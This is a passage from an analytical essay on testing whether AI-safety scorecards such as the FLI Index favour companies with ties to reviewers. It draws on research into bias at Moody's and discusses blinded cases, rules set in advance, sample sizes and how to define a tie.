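Swapping names in whole dossiers would probably fool few experts. Short invented cases would be easier to make believable. A case might describe a company that finds a dangerous ability in a model shortly before release, delays the release by two weeks and publishes only a summary of its tests. Researchers could attribute the same case to Anthropic for some reviewers and to Meta or Alibaba Cloud for others. Each reviewer could grade dozens of cases, which would provide more data than nine dossiers.

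Reviewers would have to agree in advance to see some fictional or altered material, and their answers should not count toward a published ranking. A rater would need to run the exercise separately from its normal grading. The exercise would then measure how reviewers behave when they know someone is checking them, and they may be more careful than usual.

### Publishing rules in advance

Raters could also limit favoritism by deciding how much an event should change a grade before they know which company will be involved. A rule might take one grade step in Safety Frameworks from any company that weakens a published safety commitment, unless the company replaces it with an equally binding one. The rater would then apply the rule to every company and publish a reason for each exception.

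Anyone could check the results against the rule by subtracting the score change the rule required from the change the company received. If Anthropic was supposed to lose 0.3 points in a domain but gained 0.3, the difference would be 0.6 points in its favor. One such difference might reflect an improvement elsewhere. If the differences kept favoring Anthropic while companies distant from the AI safety community received the full penalty, leniency would be a better explanation.

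The break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed after FLI had collected its evidence would be a useful test of favoritism. FLI could announce before its next edition how much a break-in should lower a company's score, depending on the harm done, how quickly the company stopped it and whether the company reported it voluntarily. Some credit for voluntary reporting would be sensible, since penalizing companies only for the failures they disclose would encourage them to hide failures.

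However, FLI already knows which companies were involved, so a biased rater could write a rule to suit one of them. Someone outside FLI could draft the rule from descriptions that omit the companies' names. Rules for events that haven't happened yet would be more convincing, because nobody could be sure which company would benefit.

The rules should also cover timing. Moody's eventually downgraded its shareholders' companies, but more slowly, and comparing only the final ratings would have missed the delay. The Future of Life Institute describes its Index as biannual, so a reviewer who waited one edition to penalize a favored company would delay the penalty by about six months. A rule could require penalties to take effect in the first edition after the event becomes public.

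Rules have drawbacks because companies could rewrite a commitment to barely satisfy a rule's wording, and some important events will fit no rule. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping their grades consistent. Reviewers could remain free to depart from a rule if they had to explain each exception. Outsiders could then check whether reviewers made exceptions more often for companies close to the AI safety community.

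### Seven reviewers and nine companies

Kedia and colleagues compared 927 bonds linked to Moody's shareholders with 8,623 others. The FLI Index has only nine companies and seven reviewers, and not every reviewer grades every domain, so even a perfectly designed comparison of the existing panel would often be inconclusive.

The small number of reviewers severely limits what this test can show. Suppose three of the seven reviewers had ties to Anthropic, and those three put the widest gaps between Anthropic's scores and a distant developer's. There are 35 ways to choose three people out of seven, so this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence of favoritism, but it requires the most extreme result possible. If only one reviewer had ties, the most extreme result would occur by chance 14% of the time. In a domain with four reviewers, two of them with ties,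 the figure would be 17%. In either of these cases, no ordering of the reviewers could be strong evidence of favoritism.

The size of the effect would be just as uncertain. The gap between the close and the distant developer might vary among similar reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, though that figure is only a guess. With three tied and four untied reviewers, the standard error of F would then be about 0.38 points, almost as large as the invented estimate of 0.4. Researchers would need about 25 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.4.

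Combining the four editions would help less than the total of 28 panel places implies, because four people filled 16 of them. If one reviewer has liked Anthropic since 2024, counting that opinion four times does not provide four independent observations.

Outside researchers could partly avoid the problem by recruiting their own panel. FLI already publishes the grading sheets and the companies' survey answers, so the new reviewers could grade the same evidence, and researchers could compare the two panels' grades. This would copy the comparison between Moody's and S&P, with FLI's panel in place of Moody's. Under the same guess about variation, 25 new reviewers would reduce the standard error to about 0.21 points. The new panel would need a similar range of expertise, or differences in knowledge could be mistaken for bias.

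Adding reviewers would not make up for having too few companies to compare. If Anthropic is the only developer close to the AI safety community, anything unusual about Anthropic that one panel understands better than the other could be mistaken for favoritism. The 927 bonds came from several dozen companies in Berkshire's and Davis's holdings, so what was unusual about any one company mattered less.

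### Who counts as tied

Kedia and colleagues could define a tie by the size of a shareholding and how long the investor had held it. To check whether their choice of threshold mattered, they also tried a stricter definition, which left 275 related bonds, and a looser one, which produced 2,168. Moody's leniency appeared under both.

Ties in AI safety are harder to define. If the definition covers only people who currently own shares in a rated company, work there or have a close relative there, all seven of FLI's reviewers may have no ties, judging by the public record. If it covers anyone who receives money from a donor who has also invested in Anthropic, much of the academic field may have ties. Either definition could leave few or no people in one of the two groups. People who suspect FLI and people who trust it would also have an incentive to choose the definition that suits them.

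Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing several definitions of a tie before seeing any grades and reporting the result for each. The narrowest might include shares, pay and close relatives. A second could add research grants and recent jobs, and a third could add friendships and shared homes. Researchers should record agreement with a company's views separately, because the test is meant to distinguish such agreement from ties to the company.

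A reviewer can have ties to several companies. Someone who worked at OpenAI with people who later founded Anthropic might favor both companies, or might favor one and resent the other. Researchers would therefore need to record each reviewer's ties to each company, rather than divide the panel permanently into insiders and outsiders.

### What raters would have to release

Some of these tests can be run using only public material, but others require grades and declarations that FLI keeps private or may not collect.

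| Test | Already public | Still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tied and untied reviewers | Grading sheets, survey answers, reviewers' names | Each reviewer's grade for each company and domain; a declaration of ties |
| FLI's panel and a new panel | Grading sheets, letter grades for each domain | Exact domain scores; the number of reviewers per domain |
| Names removed or swapped | Grading sheets | Reviewers willing to take part; edited dossiers; their guesses about the companies |
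| Rules published in advance | Grades from earlier editions, summaries of reviewers' comments | Dated rules; exact domain scores; a reason for each exception |

Exact domain scores would be the easiest to release because each is an average and would usually reveal little about any one reviewer. At present, scores that differ by up to 0.3 or 0.4 points can receive the same letter grade, and that difference is as large as the favoritism researchers would be looking for.

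Individual grades are more sensitive, because confidentiality may help reviewers criticize companies that could later fund or employ them. Replacing names with numbers would offer little protection on a panel of seven, because a declared tie to a particular company could identify a reviewer. FLI could instead give the complete grades and declarations to an independent statistician, who would publish the estimate and its uncertainty without the underlying data. The statistician should have no ties to FLI or the rated companies, and should publish the method before receiving the grades.

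AI Lab Watch is one person's work, so reviewers with ties to the companies can't be compared with reviewers without them. Outsiders could instead apply its criteria to the same evidence and see how far their scores differed from its own. SaferAI could have two people score every framework separately, then publish both sets of scores and any ties the scorers have to the companies.

### Lenient grading and the choice of criteria

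Even with enough reviewers and complete data, these tests would address only part of the dispute. A scorecard might award 3 points to developers with a published safety framework and 1 point to those without one. If Company A has published a framework and Company B has not, reviewers with and without ties would all give A 3 points and B 1, so the estimate of favoritism would be zero. If researchers swapped the names, the company with the framework would still get 3.

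That result would be the same whether or not safety frameworks prevent disasters. It would also be the same if the rater had chosen the criterion because friends at Company A were about to publish a framework. The tests examine how reviewers apply a standard, and everyone in the example has applied it consistently. A rule published in advance has the same limit, since a rater can apply a poorly chosen rule fairly.

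Researchers could test the criteria themselves by checking whether they predict outcomes. This is easier for credit ratings, which concern a fairly clear event, a borrower's failure to repay. Berg and colleagues contrast this with ESG performance, where raters must interpret diverse and changing values. AI safety involves both kinds of judgment. Researchers could check whether companies with better Risk Assessment grades later had fewer break-ins, after allowing for how capable their models were and how readily they reported incidents. But they could not use incident counts to decide how much the concentration of power should matter compared with privacy or the risk of a pandemic.

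Outcomes can be too rare to test ratings against, even when everyone agrees on what to count. Kedia and colleagues wanted to check Moody's favorable ratings against actual defaults, but none of the 927 related bonds defaulted within two years of issue, so they had to use estimated default risks and market prices instead. A scorecard concerned with catastrophes that have never happened has even less to check its criteria against, so people will have to argue for or against those criteria on other grounds.
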